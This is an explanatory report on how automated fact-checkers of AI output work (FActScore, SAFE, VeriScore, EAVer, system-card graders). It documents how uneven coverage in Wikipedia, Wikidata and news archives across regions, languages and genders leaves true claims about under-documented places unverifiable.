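# How uneven world knowledge on the web limits retrieval-grounded oversight of AI outputs

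## How AI outputs are checked against retrieved sources

Retrieval-grounded oversight means checking an AI model's output against documents retrieved from the web or another collection. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and they write far more than people could check by hand, so developers and researchers leave much of the checking to a second system, called the verifier. The verifier is usually a language model with a search tool. It retrieves documents, compares them with a claim and returns a verdict.

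A verifier can only compare a claim with published material, and the web has a great deal about some places and topics and very little about others. A useful measure of this is coverage, the share of true claims about a subject that can be found in at least one document the verifier can access. Coverage is high for the mayor of a capital city but may be close to zero for the mayor of a remote town of 6,000 people. Places and topics with low coverage are called under-documented.

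### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about that small town and gets this answer, in which every claim is true: "Rosa Mamani, a former nurse, has been mayor since 2023 and opened the town's first clinic." (The mayor and the town are fictional.)

The verifier first splits the sentence into claims that can be right or wrong separately. This sentence contains five: Mamani is the mayor, she took office in 2023, she used to be a nurse, she opened a clinic, and the clinic was the town's first. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "she opened a clinic" becomes "Rosa Mamani, mayor of [town], opened a clinic there". The verifier then writes search queries, perhaps combining her name with the town's, and fetches the pages or snippets that the search engine ranks highest. A language model reads these alongside the claim and picks a label. Finally, the verifier combines the labels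 into a score, most simply the share of claims marked "supported".

If the search finds only one regional news story about the election, which names Mamani and gives the date, two of the five claims are marked as supported and the answer scores 40%. An equally true sentence about the mayor of the capital might score 100%. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell that the difference comes from the available sources rather than from the chatbot.

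### FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and EAVer

The method took shape in 2023, when Min and colleagues published FActScore. It breaks a text into "atomic facts" and measures the share that a reliable source supports. FActScore uses only Wikipedia as its source and labels each fact either "supported" or "not supported". Its own prompts ask for biographies of notable people, for whom Wikipedia is a reasonable source. Mamani very probably has no Wikipedia article. If a verifier finds nothing about her nursing career, it has to label a claim about that career "not supported", the same label it would give an outright invention.

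SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can also retrieve sources such as regional newspapers. It is thorough but expensive. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 13 calls for a single claim: two to a language model to make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to Google and one for the verdict. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also searches the web, but first sets aside content that nobody could verify, such as opinions. Its three-label form separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims on which the evidence is inconclusive. Other systems label inconclusive cases "unclear", "unverifiable" or "not enough information".

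These methods follow a fixed procedure and mostly check each claim separately. Agentic verifiers instead let the model decide when to search, what to search for and when it has enough information. One example is EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2026. The model lists the claims in an answer, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups the claims that concern the same person, place or event. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, without searching. Otherwise it searches for information on the whole group, summarizes the results in a short memo and uses the memo to judge each claim. It can reuse the memo for later claims. EAVer learned this routine from 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model that was given the correct labels.

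This method needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with over 100 for SAFE, but it never checks some claims against a document. On average this seems to do no harm. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches per answer rose from 4.1 to 7.7 on one test set, and accuracy fell slightly. The averages could still hide errors about small towns, where a model that confidently remembers the previous mayor would never look up the current one.

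EAVer's verdicts matched the reference labels for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence ones. The paper's explanation is that low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make queries specific, while half-familiar claims lead to broad queries and muddled evidence. Rosa Mamani's name and her town's would also make a specific query, but a verdict can match the reference label and still be wrong. If the people or programs that made the reference also found nothing about an obscure claim, "unsupported" counts as the correct answer even when the claim is true.

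The same problem affects the measure of a verifier's most dangerous mistake. The false support rate is the share of false claims that the verifier marks as supported, but Zheng and colleagues calculate it as a share of all claims whose reference label is "unsupported". If a verifier finds the one municipal PDF that confirms Mamani's years as a nurse, but the reference labels the claim "unsupported", the verifier's correct verdict counts as false support.

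With that caveat, their figures are the best side-by-side comparison of these methods. They ran FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on two sets of claims. One set has 22,532 claims from VeriFastScore, and the other has 6,954 claims from FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labelled. VeriFastScore is also the name of a verifier, which collects evidence sentence by sentence and then labels the claims in one pass.

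| Verifier | Searches per answer | False support rate, VeriFastScore claims | False support rate, FaStFact-Bench claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | none | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 69% | 42% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (on Qwen3-8B) | 3 | 42% | 36% |

These rates are high. SAFE passed about two thirds of the unsupported claims in both sets, despite its searches. The older methods would probably do better with a current model, and the rates cover only claims that a verifier extracted in wording close to the reference. For FActScore on FaStFact-Bench, those were a minority. Still, language models without special training tend to label claims "supported". When checking claims about an under-documented town, a verifier can accept false claims because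 they sound right, as well as reject true ones because it finds no page to support them.

### Where the checks serve as oversight

AI developers run verifiers of this kind on their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a language model with web access that checks answers for major and minor factual errors. The answers respond to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. By this verifier's count, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5's "thinking" version were wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8%, compared with 22.0% for o3.

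To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and took this as grounds for trusting it. This is a little hard to reconcile with the results for the four models in the chart, where the grader marked at most 13% of claims as wrong. If the validation claims were a random draw from the same traffic, claims that only the grader marked wrong could explain at most 13 points of the 25-point disagreement. The other 12 or more points would have to be claims that people marked wrong and the grader passed, which doesn't fit OpenAI's description. Presumably the validation sample had a higher share of flagged claims than ordinary traffic.

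Agreement with human raters is weak evidence that a grader is accurate on under-documented subjects. A rater who has never been to Mamani's town will probably search the same web as the grader, so both can make the same mistake.

For a second test in the same card, OpenAI took prompts from two public collections, FActScore's biographies and LongFact's questions about specific objects and broad concepts. The verifier, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten by browsing the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. It can use "unsure" for claims it finds nothing about.

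OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) continues this practice. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, and the rate here is the share of claims in which the grader identified an error. Because the domains are divided by subject, the results don't show how the rate varies by place. A model could have a rate below 1% on current events and news and still do badly on news from most of the world's small towns if few users ask about them.

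In August 2026 OpenAI used a grader with web access to check answers to three deliberately hard sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations where users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that month's update. OpenAI warns that such sets do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

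Results also depend on whether a grader counts errors per claim or per answer. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported that on user-flagged conversations the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because the newer model made more claims per answer. In a hypothetical case where 5% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate falls to 4% but the answer grows to thirteen claims, the chance is 41%.

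Unlike a web search, a user who flags an error may know the correct answer first-hand. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI measures both whether the model makes any error in a flagged conversation and whether it repeats the specific error the user reported. A resident who reports that the chatbot named the wrong mayor for their town has supplied a fact that may not be on the web. This only helps with places whose residents use the product and report its errors.

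Companies also put verifiers between a model and its users. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model reads retrieved documents before it answers. A filter can then check the answer against those documents and withhold or flag whatever they don't support. The filter doesn't need to run its own search because it uses the documents the model already received. Developers can also use factuality scores as a training reward, in which case the verifier's blind spots affect what the next model says.

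### Grounded is not the same as true

Such a filter tests whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the supplied documents support it. This is different from testing whether the answer is true, as the example of Mamani's town shows.

Suppose the town's website hasn't been updated since the election and still lists Mamani's predecessor as mayor. A chatbot retrieves the page and names the predecessor, giving a false answer that is grounded in an official source. If the chatbot instead names Mamani because its training data included a local radio station's post about her swearing-in, the answer is true, but the filter will flag it as ungrounded because the outdated page is the only one it has.

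An outdated source seldom matters much when a topic is well documented. If a capital city's website is out of date, dozens of other pages have the correct information, and a search will probably find several of them. When only one page covers a topic, the verdict depends entirely on that page.

A verifier with open web access can search more widely than a filter with a fixed set of documents, but both only compare text with text. "Supported" means the verifier found a document that agrees with the claim, and "not supported" means it did not.

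### Four conditions for a correct verdict

For a verifier to mark a true claim as supported, and to do so because of evidence, four things have to hold.

A claim can be checked against retrieved sources only if somebody has written the relevant fact down. The fact that Mamani used to be a nurse may be common knowledge in the town but appear in no document.

The verifier must be able to retrieve the document. For FActScore, the document must be in Wikipedia. For a verifier with web search, the search engine must have indexed it, which excludes paper minutes in the town hall and may well exclude a radio bulletin or a post in a closed group.

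To find the relevant page, the verifier has to search with the right words, perhaps in the right language, and the page has to rank high enough for the verifier to open it. During EAVer's training, for example, the search tool returned only the top three results.

The model must also read the page correctly. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to get wrong. The researchers also collected cases in which EAVer had gathered enough evidence for the right verdict but still gave the wrong one. They built 794 training pairs from these cases, of which 405 corrected a false "supported" verdict and 389 a false "unsupported" one.

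The chance of success is the product of the four, each taken as a share of the cases that survived the one before:

$$e = w \times a \times f \times r$$

Here $w$ is the share of true claims that somebody wrote down, $a$ the share of those that are accessible, $f$ the share of those that the search finds, and $r$ the share of those that the model reads correctly. Coverage is $w \times a$. With 0.9 for each factor, $e$ is about 0.66, so the check misses about a third of the true claims even on a well-documented subject. With 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which are only guesses for a small town, $e$ is about 0.25. The verdict is "not supported" whether nobody wrote the fact down or the model misread a good page, so it doesn't show which condition failed.

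The support rate, the share of true claims that a verifier marks as supported, can be higher than $e$ because verifiers also pass some claims for which they have no evidence. If a verifier passes a share $u$ of the true claims for which it has no evidence, the support rate is $e + (1 - e)u$. For the small town, where $e$ is 0.25, a $u$ of 0.4 gives a support rate of 0.55, which looks good for such an obscure place. But if the verifier passes false claims at the same rate $u$, it also marks 40% of them as supported. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false support rate for the same subject.

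## Which places Wikipedia covers and which it leaves out

Wikipedia is probably the most important single site for these checks, and it is also the easiest to measure. FActScore uses only Wikipedia, and Wikipedia often appears near the top of the results for verifiers that search the whole web. Its data is public, and many of its articles are geotagged with the coordinates of the place they describe, so researchers can count articles by country. At the end of 2025 Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, about 7 million of them in English, according to the Pew Research Center report *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). The number of subjects is much smaller, because a single subject, such as a capital city, may have articles in 200 languages.

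### The Oxford maps

Mark Graham and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published a map of geotagged Wikipedia articles in 2009. Germany had one article for every 65 square kilometres and Chad one for every 17,000, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Wikipedia knowledge deserts Africa fact of the day* (2009). Chad covers about 1.28 million square kilometres, so it had about 75 articles. Antarctica had more articles than all but one of Africa's 53 countries.

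Coverage was also very uneven per person, which is a fairer measure than area for a country that is largely desert. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geotagging reveals Wikipedia is not quite so equal after all* (2014) reports that Europe, with around 10% of the world's people, had nearly 60% of the geotagged articles, while Asia, with 60% of the people, had less than 10%. Europe therefore had well over 30 times as many articles per person as Asia.

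The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* counts geotagged articles in 44 languages as of November 2012. The count excludes articles with more than four geotags, which are mostly lists, and gives each remaining article one location. Of the 3,336,473 articles left, slightly more than half were about places inside a circle of western and central Europe with about 2.5% of the world's land. *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014), a longer post by the institute on the same data, puts Africa's share at 2.6%, although the continent has 14% of the world's people and 20% of its land. Articles inside the European circle averaged 419 words, compared with 455 elsewhere, so counting words instead of articles barely changes the circle's share.

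Language widened the gap for many readers. Almost every Arabic-speaking country in the Middle East had more articles about it in English than in Arabic. The Arabic edition had 433 geotagged articles about Egypt and 2,428 about Italy.

### What has changed since then

Dittus and Graham (2019), in *Wikipedia's Global Geography*, repeated the exercise with data from early 2018. They found more than 7 million geotags in about 300 languages, roughly double the 2012 count in 44 languages. They reported real growth in global coverage and a tenfold increase over their first map, but that map covered only English. Even the doubling overstates the growth, because the new map counts every geotag and covers many more languages. Europe and North America still had the densest coverage. In the same year, the Oxford Internet Institute reported that Africa had almost twice Europe's population but only 15%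 as many articles, which is less than a tenth as many per person.

A more recent figure for Africa is higher but harder to interpret. In *African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia* (2025), Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, put the continent's share of articles at around 10%. The 2012 figure of 2.6% covers only geotagged articles, and the newer one comes without a definition, so it is unclear how much of the apparent fourfold rise is real.

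An undated proposal on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, estimates that only 2.5% of English Wikipedia relates to Africa. If both figures are about right, some 6.6 million articles concern Africa, and only about 175,000 of them are in English. A verifier that reads only English Wikipedia would benefit little from the rest. Many of those may also be program-generated pages, which tend to contain very little.

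### Why the gap stays open

As *Survival of the Notable* (2024) explains, Wikipedia's guidelines count a subject as "notable" if several independent, reliable sources have covered it, and editors delete articles about subjects that aren't. Rosa Mamani has appeared in one regional news story, so she probably wouldn't qualify for an article. Her town probably would, because English Wikipedia presumes that legally recognized towns are notable. But the town's article can only contain what somebody has already published, so an editor who has known Mamani for years can't add that she used to be a nurse if no source has reported it.

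A thin local press leaves some subjects without an article and others with a very short one. It probably also leads to deletions. *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) found that editors deleted 20–25% of all new pages, many within hours or even minutes, and a large share for lack of notability. That figure is old and covers new pages of every kind, so it doesn't show whether articles about poorly covered regions are deleted more often, but the notability rule makes that likely. For example, if a Chadian novelist's reviews appeared only in print, an editor in another country could search the web, find one passing mention and correctly follow the rules by voting to delete the novelist's article.

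Local editors are best placed to rescue such an article because they can read the local press and visit the library, but there are few of them. Alikhan says that only 2% of Wikipedia's editors are in Africa. In 2014 the continent made slightly fewer edits than the Netherlands, and the Oxford Internet Institute found that Africa still fell short after adjusting for the number of people online. Outsiders therefore do much of the writing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* reports that about 25% of the edits to articles about sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America came from within those regions, compared with about 75% for Europe, Oceania and North America.

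Graham (2014) reports in *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content* that population, broadband access and the number of edits made from a country account for much of the difference in coverage between countries. The number of edits is partly an effect of coverage as well as a cause, since people are more likely to edit an encyclopedia that already covers their surroundings. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had far fewer articles than the model predicted, despite their wealth and fast internet. The Oxford group also found that editors in low-income countries were more likely to write about richer, better-connected places than about their own.

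In *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes that Wikipedia usually gains an editor when someone reads an article, notices an error or a gap, and clicks "edit". A resident of Mamani's town who finds no article about the town in her own language cannot start that way. If she creates the article and another editor deletes it, she may not come back. According to *Investigating Deletion*, newcomers who leave often give the deletion of their good-faith pages as a reason.

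The trend in editor numbers is mixed. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. The Economist's *Wikipedia's future lies in poorer countries* reports that the number of volunteers has levelled off in the West but is growing fast in Asia and Africa. If those volunteers stay and write about where they live, the gap in coverage should narrow.

More volunteers can't fix a shortage of sources, however. This is a particular problem for African science, which makes up less than 1% of Wikipedia's coverage, according to Alikhan. In the same article, the anthropologist Job Mwaura blames poor research funding and foreign-owned journals that don't favour work from the continent. Eugene Agbor Egbe, a Cameroonian engineer, has trained more than 1,000 engineers from five African countries to write about the continent's innovators, but they will still need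 published articles to cite.

### Why article counts mislead

The second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. It had 6.1 million articles in January 2025, or roughly one for every three or four speakers. Hindi Wikipedia, by Henner's figures, had 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, or one for every 3,750. A program called Lsjbot, built by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, created most of the Cebuano articles from databases.

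*How Good is Your Wikipedia* (2024) quotes an earlier estimate that bots created 99% of Wikipedia articles in Cebuano and 90% in Waray, both Philippine languages, and 68% in Swedish. If those shares still hold, the Cebuano and Swedish editions alone contain nearly 8 million bot-written articles, out of 66 million articles across all languages.

A bot-created article is typically a stub of a few sentences. It may give a village's province, coordinates and altitude. A verifier could use it to confirm that the village exists, but not to check who the mayor is or whether the village has a clinic. A bot can therefore fill an empty region of the map with articles while hardly changing the share of true claims about the region that a verifier could confirm.

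*How Good is Your Wikipedia* tested a filter that removes poor text from each Wikipedia edition. Editions with more bot-written articles lost more of their content. The expanded version, *How Good is Your Wikipedia* (2026), also reports that language models trained on the filtered text mostly did at least as well as models trained on the unfiltered text, which suggests that the removed text held little a model could use.

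Human editors also produce articles in bulk. The Egyptian Arabic edition has almost 400,000 more articles than the main Arabic one, but almost half of them contain fewer than 50 words, according to *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024). Its editors produced many of them by inserting translated phrases into a template. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 106 Swahili articles on general concepts and flagged 41.5% as the work of bots or a translation tool. The rate was 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European languages. These figures are rough because the check identified bots partly by usernames ending in "bot". A translated article can also be a good one.

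A few enthusiasts can also distort a small edition's coverage. In 2011 Graham noticed that Swahili Wikipedia had unusually many articles about places in Turkey, and attributed this to dedicated editors who had created many stubs.

English Wikipedia also has many thin articles. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023) reports that more than 80% of English Wikipedia's content falls in the two lowest grades of the site's quality scale. So even in English, an article about a town may not contain the fact a verifier needs.

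Article counts can also make coverage look worse than it is. A town without its own article may have several paragraphs in the article about its district, and a small edition may describe its home region in detail. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographic intersections of languages in Wikipedia* shows dense coverage of Galicia, the Basque Country and Catalonia in Galician, Basque and Catalan. None of these three editions is among the largest, but the Basque one may well be the best source on a village in the Basque hills.

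For these reasons, people who track small editions look at more than the number of articles. greenman.co.za's *African Language Wikipedias* (2025), a regular tally, also lists active editors and "depth", a rough indicator of quality based largely on how much each article is edited. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation have considered counting how many of 1,000 essential articles each edition has, and assessing their quality. That would measure coverage of general topics such as gravity, but not of local ones such as Yoruba festivals. In *Language Gap metrics brainstorming* (2024), the team's working notes, one researcher calls such local knowledge "the harder part", because other language editions probably won't write about it.

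### Women, villages and oral knowledge

Wikipedia's coverage of people also has gaps. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) covers 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 who have biographies in at least two language editions. Of these, 77.9% lived in Europe or North America.

The most recent figures for people of all periods come from Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as short machine-readable statements, such as "place of birth: Lima". In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) analysed the entries of 6.5 million people in August 2026. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements. Only 38% of the entries stated a citizenship, so the balance among the rest could be different.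 *Filling in the Blanks* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata, cites a study that found a larger tilt towards richer countries than users' information needs would suggest.

Women made up 28.7% of the people whose sex or gender Wikidata records, and 11.2% of the physicists. An earlier study put the overall share at 22% in 2021, so it may be rising. The editor Ruby Brown recalls in Global Voices' *How initiatives to narrow Africa’s digital gap are affecting women’s representation* (2026) that fewer than 20% of biographies on English Wikipedia were of women in 2019. Part of the imbalance exists because fewer women could become generals or professors in the past, and part because newspapers and historians chose to write less about women's work. Gender and regional gaps also compound, and Kronk calculates that women from outside Western Europe and North America have about 11% of the representation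 expected from their numbers.

Kronk's most striking result is that only 2.5% of birthplaces were rural, against a global baseline of 27.4%. This figure is uncertain because the method couldn't classify every recorded birthplace. It classified those of 1,843,024 people but not those of another 508,270, for example because the place had no coordinates, which villages are more likely than cities to lack. If all of the unclassified birthplaces were rural, the share would be 24%, close to the baseline. The true share is presumably between 2.5% and 24%.

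There is also an error in the other direction, because Kronk's "urban" category includes small towns, quite possibly even one of 6,000 people like Mamani's. Places that are hard to document may therefore be scarce in both the urban and rural categories.

Some knowledge is absent because nobody has written it down. A community may pass on its founding story, the uses of local plants or the boundaries of its grazing land by word of mouth. Wikipedia bans original research, so an editor can't record an elder and cite the recording; a publisher, museum or university has to release the material first. The rule protects Wikipedia from made-up claims, since readers could not check what the elder said, but it can also make a community's best-established facts impossible to cite.

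### What other languages and Wikidata add

Other language editions of Wikipedia contain much that the English one lacks. *Mapping Wikipedia's Geolinguistic Contours* (Dittus and Graham, 2019) found that the local language is a dominant source of articles about local places in Armenian-, Catalan- and Malay-speaking areas. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Promoting epistemic equity by surfacing knowledge gaps* (2026), tested WikiGap, an interface that shows readers of English Wikipedia what other editions add. Participants began to doubt that the English article was complete.

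A verifier could also gain from checking local-language editions of Wikipedia, but the benefit would vary by place. In Catalonia, a check against Catalan Wikipedia should confirm many claims that an English-only check would miss. For many countries in the Global South (a term Dittus and Graham don't define in their summary), English has more articles than the native languages do, so adding the local edition helps much less.

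Wikidata can hold facts about people who have no Wikipedia article in any language, because its entry rules are looser. Mamani could have an entry on the strength of an official list of mayors, and a program could read it whatever language the list was in. People searching by name or description depend on the text that volunteers have added in each language, and Kronk measured how many of the 6.5 million entries have it:

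| Language | Entries with a name in that language | Entries with a short description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 41.5% | 19.8% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The missing names matter more in Hindi than in Swahili because Swahili uses the same alphabet as English. A Swahili search for "Rosa Mamani" can match the English entry, but a search for the same name in Hindi script may not.

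The entries are also sparse. Nearly two thirds of the people in Kronk's data have no birthplace on record, so a verifier that checked birthplaces against Wikidata alone would usually find none, even for people with entries.

Wikidata's coverage does not always follow wealth or population. Among people whose language Wikidata records, 7.4% speak or write Czech and 0.17% Hindi. A likely reason is that volunteers imported Czech library catalogues, which list thousands of authors. Indonesia accounts for 4.1% of citizenship statements, slightly more than its share of the world's population. When an institution lets others reuse a reliable list, volunteers can fill a gap in Wikidata much faster than they could write the corresponding Wikipedia articles.

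## Gaps in news archives and web corpora

A verifier that finds nothing on Wikipedia can still search the news, which is probably its best chance of confirming a claim about Rosa Mamani. That only works if a newspaper covers her town, puts its stories online and gives access to crawlers, the programs that download web pages for search engines and archives.

### News outlets and stories by country

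Nobody has a complete count of the world's news, so the evidence comes from a few large archives. One belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that downloads web pages and gives the copies away. For *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) extracted 1.357 billion articles that Common Crawl had collected from about 103,000 web domains between August 2016 and April 2026. They inferred each publisher's country from clues such as domain endings (".de" for Germany), Wikidata entries and the addresses on its site. The last column below divides their counts by rough current populations.

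| Publisher's country | Articles | Share of archive | Articles per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 301.3 million | 22.2% | 90 |
| Germany | 74.7 million | 5.5% | 90 |
| India | 52.2 million | 3.9% | 4 |
| Argentina | 24.0 million | 1.8% | 50 |
| Greece | 21.2 million | 1.6% | 200 |
| Mexico | 17.9 million | 1.3% | 14 |
| 207 countries outside the top 15 | 299.1 million | 22.0% | 5 |
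| Unknown | 225.5 million | 16.6% | |

US publishers supplied slightly more articles than the 207 countries outside the top 15 combined, a group that includes China and Japan. The archive also has more articles in Greek (18.5 million) than in Mandarin (15.6 million). Chinese media surely publish more than Greek media, so much of the difference must come from how Common Crawl collects articles. Its news crawler finds stories through feeds and news sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists of new stories that publishers put on their sites. The crawler won't find a newspaper that has no such list or posts only on Facebook.

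Some languages barely appear in the archive. Yoruba has more than 40 million speakers but only 41,548 articles by one language classifier's count and 26,036 by another's. Greek has about 13 million speakers and well over a thousand times as many articles per speaker. Nigerian news sites mostly publish in English, so the low Yoruba count is better evidence of a gap in Yoruba text than of a gap in news from Nigeria.

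Small outlets do get into the archive. Two thirds of its domains fall outside the world's million most popular sites.

Media Cloud, run by a nonprofit and two American universities, holds even more stories but depends on fewer outlets. Its directory lists over a million sources, but only about 26,000 regularly supply new stories (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026, *Media Cloud 2.0*). The sources are heavily concentrated in the United States, and only 41% of the live sources have a country on record. The Media Cloud team warns that coverage follows the places and topics it and its collaborators have studied. English accounts for 44.4% of the 1.8 billion stories. Another 7.4% are in Chinese or Japanese, which the search tool doesn't properly support, so researchers may be unable to find stories that the archive contains.

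GDELT monitors news in over 100 languages and updates every 15 minutes, according to the WTO's *GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone)*. It machine-translates stories from 65 of those languages into English. Software then identifies people, places and events by matching the text against dictionaries of patterns. This makes GDELT fast but error-prone, and Bermejo's team lists duplication and misclassification among its faults. A single clash can produce several database rows, one for each pair of actors and each type of event, so row counts greatly overstate the number of stories. *Scalable prediction of global online media news virality* (2018) also notes a bias in GDELT towards US domestic news.

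GDELT has to guess even an outlet's nationality. Few outlets use a country ending such as ".uk", and most end in ".com", according to the GDELT Project's *Announcing New Source-Country Crossreferencing Dataset*. The project therefore assigns each outlet to the country that the outlet mentions most, as *Mapping The Media* describes. This method works well for newspapers in exile, but it would count a Ghanaian site that mostly covers English football as British.

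### How many events make the news

Counting the stories about a list of known events is a better test of how well an archive covers a place than checking where its publishers are based, since a French newspaper may report on Mali. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) does this for 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026, using events from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, and stories from GDELT. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, about 220 times Myanmar's 0.29.

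The extremes somewhat exaggerate the gap in coverage. Belarus has a high ratio (15.34 articles per event) because it had few violent events and plenty of political news. Ukraine is a fairer comparison because it had a full-scale war and more articles than any other country in the data. It had 4.21 articles per event, about 15 times Myanmar's figure and four times South Sudan's.

ACLED compiles its events from news reports, government sources and the communications of aid and rights groups, so somebody had reported each of the events in Myanmar. GDELT's index missed many of those reports, with fewer than one article for every three events. Nemkova thinks the true gap is larger because ACLED also misses events in places where few journalists work.

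The paper describes GDELT as mainly English-language, which is hard to reconcile with the WTO's description. Both could be partly right, because GDELT can monitor news in Burmese and still miss most of the outlets that publish in it.

*How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) found a similar result for landslides with a different method, comparing German news coverage with two disaster records. Countries that the study classes as Global North accounted for 45.6% of the landslides in the news, but 13.9% of those in one record and 24.4% of those in the other. By these records, a landslide in the North was 2.6 to 5.2 times as likely to make the German news as one in the South. Some of this is ordinary interest in nearby countries, since Europe was especially over-reported, but the effect on a verifier that relies on German news would be the same whatever the cause.

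### Who writes the news about poorer countries

A country's own press often relies on foreign news agencies, which limits how well it can make up for thin coverage abroad. The advocacy group Africa No Filter analysed 60 news outlets in 15 African countries and found that a third of their stories about Africa came from foreign news services (*New Report on African media shows western sources dominate*, The Guardian Nigeria). The dependence can be greater for events outside the continent. Research reviewed in *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) found that over 80% of sources in South African online coverage of the war in Ukraine came from Western newswires. One reason is that an agency subscription costs far less than a correspondent. Agencies write for customers in many countries, so they will report a coup but have little reason to mention who opened a clinic in a town of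 6,000.

The most detailed study of African news sites is *A Computational Mapping of Online News Deserts on African News Websites*, by Madrid-Morales, Rodríguez-Amat and Lindner (2023). They listed over 1,200 sites in 39 countries, including 150 in Nigeria, 113 in Senegal, 105 in South Africa and 17 in Burundi. In 2021 they collected 519,004 articles in English and French over a period of up to three months, and counted mentions of cities. Paris appeared 10,813 times, more than twice as often as Nairobi. Barcelona appeared more often (4,115) than Johannesburg (2,773), presumably in large part because of its football club.

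Some large African cities hardly appeared, including Dire Dawa in Ethiopia, with almost half a million people, and Cabinda in Angola, with over 700,000. The choice of languages explains part of this, since Angola's press writes in Portuguese and much of Ethiopia's in Amharic. But a verifier that searches only in English and French would miss that coverage too.

In many of these places, people get local news from the radio. A commercial local press never took hold in most African countries, and in 2022 about 69% of respondents to an Afrobarometer survey still listened to the radio every day or several times a week. Stations often broadcast in local languages and may not publish any text. If a station in Mamani's region interviewed her about her years as a nurse, thousands of people might know that she had been one, but a search engine wouldn't find it.

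### Local papers inside rich countries

Rich countries also have places without local reporting, and in the United States the number is growing. The country had 7,325 newspapers in 2005 and 4,490 in 2025, according to the annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school (Fortune, 2025). Over the same period, Medill's count of "news deserts", or counties without a local news source, rose from 150 to 213 (PRSA, *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds*, 2025). Another 1,524 counties had only one source left.

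Closures then sped up to nearly three a week. By October 2026 there were 238 such counties, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). That year's increase was the largest in at least five years. In southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch across five counties has essentially no local journalism.

This problem differs from the one in Chad. An Illinois county still has a Wikipedia article, census tables, and probably a government website that names its officials, but it loses independent reporting of new events. A verifier may easily check the county's 2020 population but find nothing on last month's school board vote.

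### Paywalls, blocked crawlers and licensing deals

AI systems can't read some of the reporting that exists online. Madrid-Morales and colleagues had to leave out South Africa's *Daily Maverick* and Kenya's *Nation* because both had paywalls at the time. Losing one title matters more in Kenya, where the *Nation* may be the only paper that sent a reporter to an event, than in a country with hundreds of free news sites.

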